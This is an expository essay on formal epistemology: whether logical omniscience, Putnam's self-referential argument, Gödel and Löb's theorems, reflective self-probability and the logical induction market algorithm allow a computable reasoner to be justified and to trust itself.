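Scientists also need more than arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues point out that physics and statistics use concepts from real analysis and geometry, and they expect computable probabilities to be even harder to find in a language that can express them. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) developed a theory of probability for higher-order logic, which can generalize about properties as well as individuals. Only the paper's brief closing outlook discusses how reasoning agents might approximate the theory.

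### Must a justified reasoner know every theorem?

The demand that a reasoner be certain of every theorem is called *logical omniscience*. Philosophers have discussed it since at least the 1960s, mostly as an unrealistic feature of theories that represent beliefs as probabilities. Mercier and colleagues conclude that, for arithmetic, no computer could meet this demand.

A computable prior cannot even give probability 1 to the correct result of every ordinary calculation. Suppose one gave every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1. We could write a program D that computes the prior's probability for the sentence "D outputs 0" precisely enough to establish either that it is below 2/3 or that it is above 1/3. D then outputs 0 if it has established the first and 1 if it has established the second. Peano arithmetic can prove what any program outputs if the program halts. So if D outputs 0,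 the prior should have given the sentence probability 1, and if D outputs 1, it should have given it probability 0. Either way, the prior gave the wrong probability to a sentence that anyone could check by running D.

Whether this matters for justification depends on what we want probabilities to measure. Carnap treated confirmation as partial entailment, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted logical truths, and analytic sentences more generally, to get the value 1 whatever the evidence. If c(h,e) measures how far e entails h, logical omniscience is to be expected, because that relation can hold between sentences before anyone has noticed it.

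But a belief is justified by the evidence and reasons *available* to the person who holds it. Suppose someone asks a woman whether 8,633 is prime. She sees that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and she knows that about four in ten numbers of that size that pass these tests are prime. Until she has time to do more, it seems reasonable for her to give "8,633 is prime" a probability of about 0.4. A logically omniscient reasoner would give it 0, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. If she were certain that it was not prime without having found a factor, her belief would be correct but less reasonable than her estimate of 0.4.

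Justification doesn't seem to require logical omniscience, even as an ideal that we excuse people for missing. That ideal seems to conflict with the advice we would give the woman, which is to look for factors and not to become certain before she finds one. And the man who believes a theorem because of a coin toss isn't justified, even though he gives it the ideal probability. So the theorem about computable priors does not show that a computable system can't describe justified belief.

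It does leave such a system needing some other account of how logic constrains belief. Mercier and colleagues note that if a prior ignores logical relations altogether, there is little point in using a logical language. They suggest looking for a middle ground, perhaps by allowing "impossible worlds" whose sentences may contradict one another. Another suggestion is to require only that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B is certain of B. If the woman learns that 89 × 97 = 8,633, and that this implies that 8,633 is not prime, she must be certain that it is not prime.

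A computable prior can easily satisfy that last requirement, but the requirement is too weak on its own. We could give every sentence that starts with "every" or "some" a probability of 1/2, independent of everything else. We could then use truth tables to compute the probability of any combination of sentences. But after a reasoner learned that toss 13 of a coin landed tails, "every toss lands heads" would still have a probability of 1/2. It would fall to 0 only after the reasoner also learned that if every toss lands heads, then toss 13 does.

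Nobody who saw toss 13 land tails could reasonably keep giving that law a probability of 1/2, but the woman can reasonably be unsure about 8,633 for a minute or two. The difference seems to be how much work each inference takes. Logical induction, a more recent method, lets a computable reasoner improve its probabilities for theorems as it spends more time computing. But a theory of justification would also have to determine how much of that work a person should do before forming a belief.

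## Could we be justified in accepting a formal theory of our own justification?

Suppose researchers solved that problem too, and wrote a program P that takes any sentence and any body of evidence and decides whether the evidence justifies accepting the sentence. P would then also have to assess the evidence for and against P itself. Putnam (1985), in *Reflexive reflections*, argued that we could not be justified in accepting such a program as a description of our own justification. This argument depends on what people would have to believe about the rule, whereas his 1963 proof is about patterns that a rule fails to learn.

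### A sentence about its own justification

Putnam's argument uses a relative of the liar paradox, the puzzle about a sentence that calls itself false. Buechner (2020), in *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*, quotes Putnam's sentence under the name CL, for "Computational Liar":

"There is no evidence on which acceptance of the sentence CL is justified."

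If P is a program, arithmetic can express the sentence once we replace "is justified" with "P accepts". Gödel's coding makes the self-reference possible. We start with the formula "there is no evidence on which P accepts the sentence we get by putting the number x into the formula with code x". We then replace x with this formula's own code, m. The resulting sentence is about itself, because it is the sentence we get by putting m into the formula with code m.

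If P accepts CL on some evidence, then CL is false, so P has accepted a mathematical falsehood. P also accepts a falsehood if it accepts the negation of CL. The negation means that P accepts CL on some evidence, so either the negation is false or P also accepts CL, which is then false. A program that never accepts a mathematical falsehood must therefore leave CL undecided.

Putnam then adds that we are justified in accepting P as a formalization of our reasoning only if we are justified in believing that P never accepts CL. CL is the statement that P never accepts CL, so anyone who meets this criterion is justified in believing CL. If P covers all justification, it must accept CL on the evidence that justifies this belief. But if P accepts CL, then CL is false, even though we were supposedly justified in believing it.

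The argument applies to any procedure that arithmetic can define, computable or not, so it also covers limit-computable rules like Solomonoff's. For systems that use degrees of confirmation, Putnam replaces "is justified" with "has instance confirmation greater than .5".

His criterion seems too strict, because a belief can be both justified and false. Suppose a famous logician mistakenly tells a student that CL is true. The student may well be justified in believing her. If P covers all justification, it would have to accept CL on this evidence, which would make CL false. P would then have accepted a mathematical falsehood, but it would have described the student's situation correctly. Putnam's defenders can avoid this problem by considering only our own body of evidence and requiring consistency instead of truth.

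### A reconstruction

The following derivation is a reconstruction along those lines, not Putnam's own wording. It takes place in a formal theory that includes arithmetic and a formula J(A), which means "A is justified on our evidence". There are four assumptions:

1. Coverage: if the theory proves A, it also proves J(A).
2. Closure: if J(A) and J(if A, then B), then J(B).
3. Transparency: if J(A), then J(J(A)). Whatever is justified is justifiedly so.
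4. Self-trust: J(not J(0 = 1)). We are justified in believing that our justification is consistent.

The theory proves closure and transparency as general principles, so coverage also applies to what follows from them. We construct K the same way as CL, so that K is equivalent to "K is not justified according to J".

| Line | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K if and only if not J(K) | Construction of K |
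| 2 | J(if K, then not J(K)) | Coverage, from 1 |
| 3 | If J(K), then J(not J(K)) | Closure, from 2 |
| 4 | If J(K), then J(J(K)) | Transparency |
| 5 | If J(K), then J(0 = 1) | Coverage and closure, from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | If not J(0 = 1), then not J(K) | Restates 5 |
| 7 | If not J(0 = 1), then K | From 1 and 6 |
| 8 | J(if not J(0 = 1), then K) | Coverage, from 7 |
| 9 | If J(not J(0 = 1)), then J(K) | Closure, from 8 |
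| 10 | J(not J(0 = 1)) | Self-trust |
| 11 | J(K) | From 9 and 10 |
| 12 | J(0 = 1) | From 5 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 5 show that if K were justified, we would be justified in believing both that K is justified and that it isn't. So if our justification is consistent, K is not justified, which means K is true. If we are also justified in believing that our justification is consistent, this reasoning justifies us in believing K, and therefore in believing a contradiction. By closure, we are then justified in believing every other sentence as well.

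David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a similar paradox about knowledge in 1960. They could assume that whatever we know is true. Justification doesn't guarantee truth, so this derivation relies on transparency and self-trust instead.

Giving up self-trust does not avoid the problem, because a much more modest belief about oneself also leads to it. Suppose a woman is justified in believing that she is *not* justified in believing that the number of stars is even. If she were justified in believing that 0 = 1, she would be justified in believing every sentence, including the one about the stars. Her belief therefore implies that she is not justified in believing that 0 = 1, and by closure she is justified in believing that too, which is line 10 again. Anyone who keeps the first three assumptions has to deny that we are ever justified in believing that we lack justification for something.

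### From Gödel's theorem to Löb's

The first three assumptions suit mathematical proof much better. If J(A) means "the theory has a proof of A", closure holds because we can join two proofs. Coverage and transparency hold because checking a proof is a calculation that can be carried out within the theory. If the theory also proved its own consistency, coverage would give us line 10. The theory would then prove both that it has a proof of 0 = 1 (line 12) and that it has no such proof. So a consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

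Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. If such a theory proves "if A is provable, then A is true" for some sentence A, it also proves A. Suppose the theory proves that conditional, and add "not A" as an axiom. The extended theory proves that the original theory has no proof of A. It therefore also proves that adding "not A" to the original theory leads to no contradiction, which means it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, the extended theory must be inconsistent, so the original theory proves A. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which A is "0 = 1".

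Löb's theorem has a counterpart for any J that meets the first three assumptions. Suppose a man is justified in believing "if I am justified in believing that the train leaves at 8:10, then it does". Then he is justified in believing that the train leaves at 8:10, even if he has never seen a timetable. A mathematician can accept that a theory proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it proves A, but it is much harder to accept that we can trust our judgement about when a train leaves only when we are already justified in believing that it leaves at a particular time.

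### Which conclusion follows?

The reconstruction might show that no formal system captures justification. Or perhaps some formal system does, but we could not be justified in believing that that particular system does.

A better-known argument from Gödel's theorem is meant to establish the first conclusion. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas put it forward in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived it in 1989. Suppose a theorem-proving machine reproduces all our mathematical reasoning. If it is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. But we can see that it is consistent. So we can do something the machine can't, and it doesn't reproduce all our reasoning.

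Putnam rejected this argument because the program describing us might be so long that nobody could read it in a lifetime, in which case we would be no better than the machine at proving it consistent. Even short systems can be too hard for us to prove consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. This system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so nobody yet knows whether the system is consistent.

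Putnam's own argument doesn't require people to prove anything that a machine can't. If P is too long to read, that is another reason we could not be justified in accepting it. Buechner accordingly calls the conclusion of Lucas and Penrose metaphysical, because it is about what minds are, and distinguishes it from epistemic conclusions about what we can justify.

In *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, Gaifman (2000) explains how a machine could reproduce our reasoning without our knowing it. If we recognize that a formal system faithfully represents our mathematical reasoning, and we trust that reasoning, we should accept that the system is consistent. But Gaifman imagines a system, T*, that represents our reasoning in a very complicated way. We could run it and check its theorems, but we could never understand it well enough to see, by mathematical reasoning, that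 it was valid. Dividing the work among many people wouldn't help, since a community of mathematicians who each follow an algorithm amounts to one large program.

Koellner makes the point precisely with a formal theory of what an idealized mathematician can know by proof. The mathematician knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what she knows. Whatever she knows is true, and she knows that she knows it. These are extreme assumptions (most logical truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe), and Koellner grants them to make things as easy as possible for Lucas and Penrose. The theory gives different results for three claims about machines.

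| Claim | Consistent with the theory? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what she can prove | Yes | William Reinhardt |
| She knows that some machine does | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| She knows of a particular machine that it does | No | William Reinhardt |

So she may know that she is a machine, but not which one. Suppose she knew that machine 50 produces exactly what she can prove. There is an arithmetical sentence G equivalent to "machine 50 never produces G". If the machine produced G, she could prove G, so G would be true and the machine would not produce it. She concludes that the machine never produces G, so G is true. But she has now proved G, so machine 50 must produce it, which contradicts her conclusion. If she knows only that some machine matches her, she can't start this proof, because she doesn't know which number to put into G.

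Koellner's theory treats "she can prove that" as an operator attached to a sentence, like "not". It can also apply this operator to code numbers with the help of a truth predicate, but the predicate covers only sentences that don't contain it. A counterpart of K would have to contain the truth predicate, so the twelve-line derivation can't be carried out. G avoids this obstacle because arithmetic can describe the output of a known machine without mentioning truth.

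These results are about mathematical proof, and justification covers much more. Still, Koellner's idealized mathematician satisfies versions of all four assumptions in the reconstruction, including self-trust, and a machine may match her exactly on arithmetic. So those assumptions alone do not rule out a formal system that captures justification. At most they support the second conclusion, that whatever system we pick, we could not be justified in believing that it captures all of our justification.

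The word "all" is essential. If P covers only our reasoning about medicine, we can be justified in believing that P never accepts CL. P doesn't have to count that belief as justified, because the belief isn't about medicine.

### Support without certainty

Buechner's main reply draws on remarks that the logician Georg Kreisel made in 1972. Gödel's second theorem does not rule out other reasons for believing that a system is consistent, such as statistical evidence or philosophical reflection, and a machine might be able to use these too. Kreisel himself thought little of the statistical approach, noting that logicians have almost no experience with it and that their confidence in *Principia Mathematica*, the system of Whitehead and Russell, comes from reflecting on what its terms mean.

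This reply works well against an argument about mathematical ability in Putnam's 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Suppose P describes everything mathematicians can prove. We list the functions that P proves to be computable for every input as f₁, f₂, f₃, …. If P is sound, this list can't include d(n) = f_n(n) + 1, for the same reason as with the earlier list of computable functions. But if mathematicians could prove that P is sound, they could also prove that d is computable for every input, and d would be on the list. So if P is sound, mathematicians cannot prove that it is. Buechner answers that no other science requires mathematical certainty. A psychologist who had tested P on thousands of mathematicians could have excellent evidence for it without a proof.

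Gaifman also allows for this kind of evidence. If a program had proved every major theorem we know and had never made an error that anyone could find, we might reasonably believe it to be consistent. That belief would not come from mathematical reasoning, so a program that captures only our mathematical reasoning need not include it.

But the program in *Reflexive reflections* is supposed to cover the psychologist's evidence as well. In 1988 Putnam described such a program as a formalization of "our powers to reason rationally *in toto*", and concluded that we could know only what we could know by its methods. The twelve lines don't require certainty, so J can stand for a modest standard of justification as long as the four assumptions hold for it. Kreisel's suggestion therefore helps only if some of our reasons lie outside the system, or if one of the assumptions fails for weaker standards.

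Buechner also argues that Putnam would have to examine every possible method of supporting P's consistency, which no algorithm could do because there are infinitely many. This doesn't seem right. Turing didn't need to examine algorithms one by one to show that none of them solves the halting problem, and a general argument about J can cover infinitely many methods in the same way.

### Can arithmetic express justification?

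The derivation needs a formula for "is justified", and Buechner doubts that one exists. Kaplan and Montague could state axioms for knowledge, but Buechner knows of no comparable account of justification and thinks the burden of providing one is Putnam's. Hensel and Miłkowski (2014), in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*, a review of Buechner's earlier book, report that he tried several ways of formalizing the notion to make Putnam's inference valid, but that none seemed to work.

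Putnam's side can answer that it doesn't need a definition of the English word. His opponent claims to have a program that gives the right verdicts, and arithmetic can define the verdicts of any program. CL is about those verdicts. Buechner replies that a notion can be formalizable without being expressible in arithmetic. This may be true of a notion we describe only by axioms, such as the operator in Koellner's theory, but it can't be true of a program's verdicts.

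A subtler difficulty is that a theory can describe the same thing in more than one way. In 1960 Solomon Feferman showed that arithmetic can prove its own consistency under some unusual descriptions of its proofs. A simple example, based on an idea of the logician J. Barkley Rosser, counts something as a proof only if no earlier proof reaches the opposite conclusion. If arithmetic is consistent, this description picks out exactly the same proofs as the usual one. But arithmetic can prove that no "proof" in this sense reaches 0 = 1, because there is a very short proof that 0 is not 1.

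Under such a description, closure or transparency fails, which blocks the derivation. But the description gives no one a reason to trust arithmetic. The definition disqualifies any proof of 0 = 1 that comes after the short proof of 0 ≠ 1, so the new consistency claim would hold even if arithmetic were inconsistent. Someone who wonders whether P's verdicts are consistent is asking about them under the ordinary description.

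### Does the argument refute itself?

Buechner had already accused Putnam of paradox in his 2003 dissertation, *A Critical Examination of Hilary Putnam's Refutation of Computational Functionalism*. Suppose Gödel's theorem applies to all our methods of inquiry, so we can't establish that any of them is consistent. Putnam used some of these methods to reach his conclusion, and Buechner argues that if they may be inconsistent, we have no justification for trusting Putnam's argument. Hensel and Miłkowski summarize the charge as the claim that Putnam's proof succeeds if and only if it fails.

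The charge seems to depend on the standard that Buechner rejected in his reply from Kreisel. Being unable to prove a method consistent doesn't mean we aren't justified in using it. People were justified in doing arithmetic long before anyone asked for a consistency proof, and very few have checked one since.

Putnam's conclusion is also conditional. He assumes that a formal system captures all our methods and that we are justified in believing so, and derives an absurd result. He doesn't have to claim that Gödel's theorem applies to all our methods, since it applies only to formal ones. His argument is no more self-defeating than assuming an algorithm solves the halting problem to show that none does. A reader who accepts the argument can reject the belief in P and keep the ordinary methods.

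The argument allows Putnam's supporters to say that we can be justified in believing our own reasoning to be consistent, as long as they don't also claim to know a program that describes all their reasoning. If they denied that we can be justified in believing this, Buechner would still have a case, because they would have no good answer to someone who asked why they rely on their reasoning.

### Lotteries, theorems and reliable methods

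Closure seems plausible when we draw a conclusion from one belief, but it is doubtful when we combine several. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. If that is enough to justify believing that a ticket will lose, we are justified in believing it of every ticket. By closure, we are then justified in believing that they will all lose, which we know to be false.

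Line 5 combines two beliefs in this way, that K is justified and that it isn't. But Putnam's version with degrees of confirmation suggests how to avoid that step. Suppose J(A) means that A has a probability above 1/2. If K has a probability above 1/2, so does "K is not justified", which follows from it. By transparency, "K is justified" also has a probability above 1/2. These two probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. So K is not justified, and therefore K is true. Since we have just proved K, coverage gives it a probability above 1/2, which is a contradiction. So rejecting closure for several beliefs at once isn't enough to avoid the contradiction.

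Coverage is easier to challenge. No computable prior gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of even 2/3, as the example of the program D shows, and people can be reasonably unsure about theorems they haven't proved. But Putnam's defenders have a good reply here too. The derivation needs coverage only for a few theorems with very short proofs, and anyone who has just followed those proofs is presumably justified in believing them.

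A reliabilist would reject the transparency assumption, since reliabilism allows a person to be justified without having any reason to think so. Putnam had attacked this view in a 1981 lecture at Berkeley, published as *Why reason can't be naturalized* (1982) and in Spanish as *¿Por qué la razón no puede ser naturalizada?* (2007). He asks us to suppose that the Dalai Lama is infallible about faith and morals. Someone who believes everything the Dalai Lama says on these subjects uses a perfectly reliable method. But if her only argument for his infallibility is that he says he is infallible, her beliefs don't seem rational.

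The example is persuasive against simple forms of reliabilism, but it doesn't establish transparency. A child who sees a dog in good light is justified in believing that there is a dog, even if she has never thought about justification. Putnam's side needs a narrower claim. If a program decides what is justified, and we have a copy, we can run it on K to see the answer. A person who knows P is in a much better position than the child to find out whether her belief is justified.

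### Levels and dates

Tarski avoided the liar paradox by dividing "true" into levels, so that no truth predicate applies to sentences containing that same predicate. We can do the same with "justified". The lowest level applies only to sentences that don't mention justification, the next level also applies to sentences about the lowest, and so on. A sentence that denies its own justification at the lowest level is then true, and it is justified at the next level without contradiction.

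Consistency proofs in mathematics form a similar hierarchy. Second-order arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on. A mathematician can have good reasons for accepting each theory in turn.

A defender of Putnam can ask at which level we accept the hierarchy as a whole. If "justified at some level" is a formula of the theory, we can use it to construct a new K. If it isn't, the theory can't express the claim that its levels cover all our justification, and our reasons for believing that claim lie outside the theory. So levels give us formal theories that we can be justified in accepting, but each is incomplete, which is compatible with Putnam's conclusion.

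Dates may work better than levels. Suppose K now means "on Monday, Anna is not justified in believing K", and that Anna doesn't think about K until Tuesday. She then realizes that she wasn't justified in believing K on Monday, so K is true. She is justified in believing K on Tuesday, which doesn't conflict with K. It seems Anna could accept a single theory of justification for every date, provided it takes her time to work out what follows from it.

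There is still something she can't justifiably believe. On Monday, she might predict that she will leave the question alone all day. If she saw that this prediction implies K and was justified in concluding it, K would be false. So a correct theory has to leave her unsure on Monday about one of its own verdicts. This limitation is strange but doesn't seem to be a serious objection to the theory.

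Putnam's supporters could object that CL is about all possible evidence, whenever anyone has it, and that a theory of what evidence supports should not depend on how far someone's thinking has got. That is reasonable to ask of Carnap's c(h,e), which was supposed to describe a logical relation. But justification depends on the reasons available to a person, and some become available only after she has done the reasoning. The woman who hadn't yet found the factors of 8,633 was reasonably unsure whether it was prime. A theory of justification needs dates to describe her correctly, and with dates the twelve-line derivation fails. Whether a computable reasoner could trust itself over time in this way is a further mathematical question.

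### Revising beliefs by rule

Anna can also change her mind, which coverage and closure don't allow for. A mathematician who discovers a contradiction withdraws an assumption rather than going on to believe everything. McCarthy (2018), in *Normativity and mechanism*, examines models of mathematical reasoning in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions, and argues that they significantly change the setting of the Lucas–Penrose debate.

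McCarthy also shows that if the different ways a reasoner's beliefs might develop must meet a condition of rational coherence, and an algorithm governs the revisions, then such a model misses some inductive inferences of the most elementary kind. Putnam's side can use this result against anyone who hopes to escape the Gödelian argument simply by making P revisable. The result also bears on whether a formal system can capture justification at all. But a defender of formal rules can question whether justified reasoners have to meet the coherence condition, or whether people always make the inferences that the algorithm misses.

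In his 1981 lecture, Putnam had already described reasoning as including criticism of its own rules. He held that we can call something reasonable only against a background of inherited practices, but that we can also use reason to criticize those practices, so they are not an algorithm we follow slavishly. He listed inductive logic among the fantasies of positivists who wanted to replace the enormous complexity of human reason with something simpler.

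This is a believable description of how people reason, but it doesn't show that no algorithm could produce the same behaviour. A program can contain rules for criticizing and replacing its other rules. If our criticism came from a program too complicated for us to recognize as our own, we would still find that we could go beyond every set of rules we managed to write down. According to Koellner, Gödel noted that if the mind were equivalent to a machine, we would mistake its inability to understand itself fully for inexhaustibility.

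## Can a computable reasoner be uncertain about logic and trust itself?

The derivation about K treats justification as all or nothing, and it gives a reasoner no time to think. Two more recent constructions relax these assumptions. The first assigns probabilities to sentences about those same probabilities. The second also lets the probabilities change from day to day as the reasoner computes more.

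### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that picks out the true sentences of its own language. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can still contain a symbol P for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to its sentences, including sentences about P. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose workshop produced the result, called it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

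The reasoner is an idealized woman whose probabilities are coherent and who is certain of every theorem. She also meets a condition called *reflection*. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

If she gives rain a probability of 0.7, she is certain that she gives it a probability between 0.69 and 0.71, but she doesn't have to be certain that it is exactly 0.7.

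Now let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2". Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. By reflection, she is certain that it is below 1/2. She is therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is above 1/2, she is certain of that too, so she is certain that G is false and P(G) is 0, which is again a contradiction. The only value left is 1/2.

She is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower interval around 1/2. But she gives "P(G) < 1/2" a probability of only 1/2, because it is equivalent to G. If reflection used ≤ in place of <, she would have to be certain that P(G) is at least 1/2, and therefore that G is false, so the contradiction would return.

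This gap has some odd consequences. G is false, since P(G) is not below 1/2, and anyone who follows the argument can see this, but she gives it even odds. She also doubts reflection, even though her probabilities satisfy it. One instance of reflection is "if P(G) < 1/2, then P('P(G) < 1/2') = 1". She is certain that the second part is false, because she is certain that the probability it mentions is close to 1/2. So she thinks this instance holds only if P(G) is not below 1/2, and she gives it a probability of 1/2.

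A sentence L that is equivalent to "P(L) < 1" causes a worse problem. If P(L) were below 1, reflection would make the reasoner certain of L, so P(L) must be 1. But then L is false, and she is certain of a falsehood about herself. She gives L probability 1 and "P(L) = 1" probability 0, which violates the transparency assumption from the derivation about K. Some failure of this kind is hard to avoid. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that even a minimal theory of self-referential probability becomes inconsistent when we add the principle "if I am certain of A, I am certain that I am certain of A". *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth and allows a sentence to have no definite probability, only a range such as 0 to 1.

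### Why the result is not an algorithm

The proof that such probabilities exist uses a fixed-point theorem, and G illustrates the idea. Suppose someone is certain that P(G) is arbitrarily close to some number x. She must then give G probability 1 if x is below 1/2 and probability 0 if x is above 1/2, but she can give it any probability from 0 to 1 if x is exactly 1/2. So 1/2 is the only fixed point, meaning the only value of x that she can also give G as its probability.

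The full proof does this for all sentences at once. Each coherent assignment of probabilities has a set of allowed answers, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that assignment, and no algorithm could compute it, because no computable assignment is both coherent and certain of every theorem of Peano arithmetic.

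*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves a similar existence result for a version of Solomonoff's rule. It concerns worlds containing agents who predict with the same rule, so what happens depends partly on the rule's own predictions. This proof too shows only that consistent predictions exist, and does not give a method that someone could use to make them.

### A market in sentences

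A usable method cannot be certain of every theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives an example of why someone might want probabilities for unproved statements. The program FairBot bases its decision on whether it can prove a particular statement within a fixed search limit. If it finds no proof, it treats a statement that is almost certainly true the same as one that is almost certainly false.

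The survey presents logical induction as one answer to this problem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.4. Each day the market sets new prices, and a slow process of deduction adds to a list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list could contain everything that Peano arithmetic proves in at most n characters.

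A *trader* is a program that places orders each day within a polynomial time limit, such as n³ steps on day n. Its orders can depend on the prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can make only a tiny change in how much it buys or sells.

We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems listed by then true. A trader *exploits* the market if, over all days and these assignments, its losses stay within some fixed limit but its gains do not. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

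Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and it gains 50 cents every day after that. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents. The trader has paid $5, and once "A or B" is on the list, the twenty shares together are worth at least $10 on every remaining assignment.

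Continuity matters because of sentences like G. Let χ be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would make money at any price. With continuous orders, a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor by combining all the traders into one and choosing prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

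1. **List the traders.** The algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program hasn't produced a valid order when its time runs out, it doesn't trade that day. The time limits deal with programs that run for ever, which made Solomonoff's mixture uncomputable.
2. **Give each trader a budget.** For each budget of b dollars, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader and scales down any order that could take its total losses past b.
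3. **Combine them.** Trader number k joins on day k, and its copy with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b). All the copies together can lose at most $2. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.
4. **Find the prices.** Imagine raising the price of whatever the combined trader wants to buy and lowering the price of whatever it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. The algorithm searches through sets of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n.

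The search always ends, because each day's orders involve finitely many sentences and an approximate fixed point is enough. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the combined trader never gains more than $1 in total. It therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

### Coherence in the limit

The price of every sentence approaches a limit. If it kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Similar arguments show that the price of every theorem approaches $1, and that when two sentences provably can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices.

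The limiting prices therefore meet the weaker conditions that Mercier and colleagues proposed for a prior over arithmetic. No computable prior can meet those conditions, but the limiting prices can because they are limit-computable, not computable. We can compute the prices on any particular day, but those are not yet coherent, and we can't tell in general how far they are from their limits.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any sentence is provable. We would search for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the sentence's price was ever too low after the computed day. If the sentence is a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. Otherwise, its limiting price is below $1, so we would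 eventually find a price that is too low. But no algorithm can decide provability in Peano arithmetic.

The limiting prices also violate Gaifman and Snir's condition connecting a general claim with its instances. For any particular length, the price of "no proof up to this length reaches a contradiction" approaches $1, but the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" approaches a value strictly between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can combine this condition with coherence in the limit, though an inductive logic that never becomes certain of a law after confirming every instance may seem unsatisfactory.

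### Learning before there is a proof

A much simpler algorithm could also reach probability 1 on every theorem, by starting at 0 and switching to 1 whenever it found a proof. The main advantage of logical induction is that it can recognize patterns much earlier.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this in general. For each n, "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because we can run the program and check, but this takes 2ⁿ days. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. If it fell below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a profit of more than a cent. The same is true of any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, however long their proofs are.

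The market can also learn how sentences are related. Even if nobody can predict which of the three outputs the slow program will give, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to about $1. And if no trader can find a pattern in some distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents while the calculation is pending. Pricing the digit this way is much like giving "8,633 is prime" an estimate of 0.4.

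Sentences about the market's own prices cause no contradiction either. Let χ_n be true exactly if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. As n grows, that price approaches 80 cents, eventually coming so close that no trader can tell which side it will fall on. The probabilistic version of the K argument relied on the assumption that a reasoner gives K a high probability once K is provable. Here, the obvious proof or disproof of χ_n requires running the market up to day n, so it comes too late to affect that day's price.

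### The self-trust theorem

Over time, the market also comes to trust its own future prices. The theorem has this form:

E_n[1(A_n) × Ind(P_f(n)(A_n) > p_n)] ≳ p_n × E_n[Ind(P_f(n)(A_n) > p_n)].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A_n | The nth sentence in a series that a polynomial-time program can write down |
| f(n) | A day later than n, which an algorithm can work out in time polynomial in f(n) |
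| P_f(n)(A_n) | The price of A_n on that later day |
| p_n | A threshold between 0 and 1, which can depend continuously on prices up to day n |
| Ind(...) | 0 if the later price is at most p_n, 1 if it is above p_n + δ_n, and rising in a straight line in between |
| δ_n | A positive fraction, also from a series that a polynomial-time program can write down |
| 1(A_n) | 1 if A_n is true and 0 if it is false |
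| E_n | The expected value according to the prices on day n |
| ≳ | "Is at least", apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero as n grows |

Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and today's prices give Ind an expected value of 0.2, which means roughly a 20% chance that the later price of A_n will be above 0.95. Then the expected value on the left is at least about 0.19. Dividing 0.19 by 0.2 shows that, on the supposition that the later price will be above 0.95, the market gives A_n a probability of at least about 0.95, even though today's price may be only 0.30.

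Ind rises gradually because the self-trust property would be false with a sharp threshold. Let A_n be true if and only if its price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. If we learn that this price will be at least 50 cents, we can conclude that A_n is false, so we shouldn't trust the later price. If we learn only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, A_n could still be true or false, and a probability of about 1/2 is reasonable.

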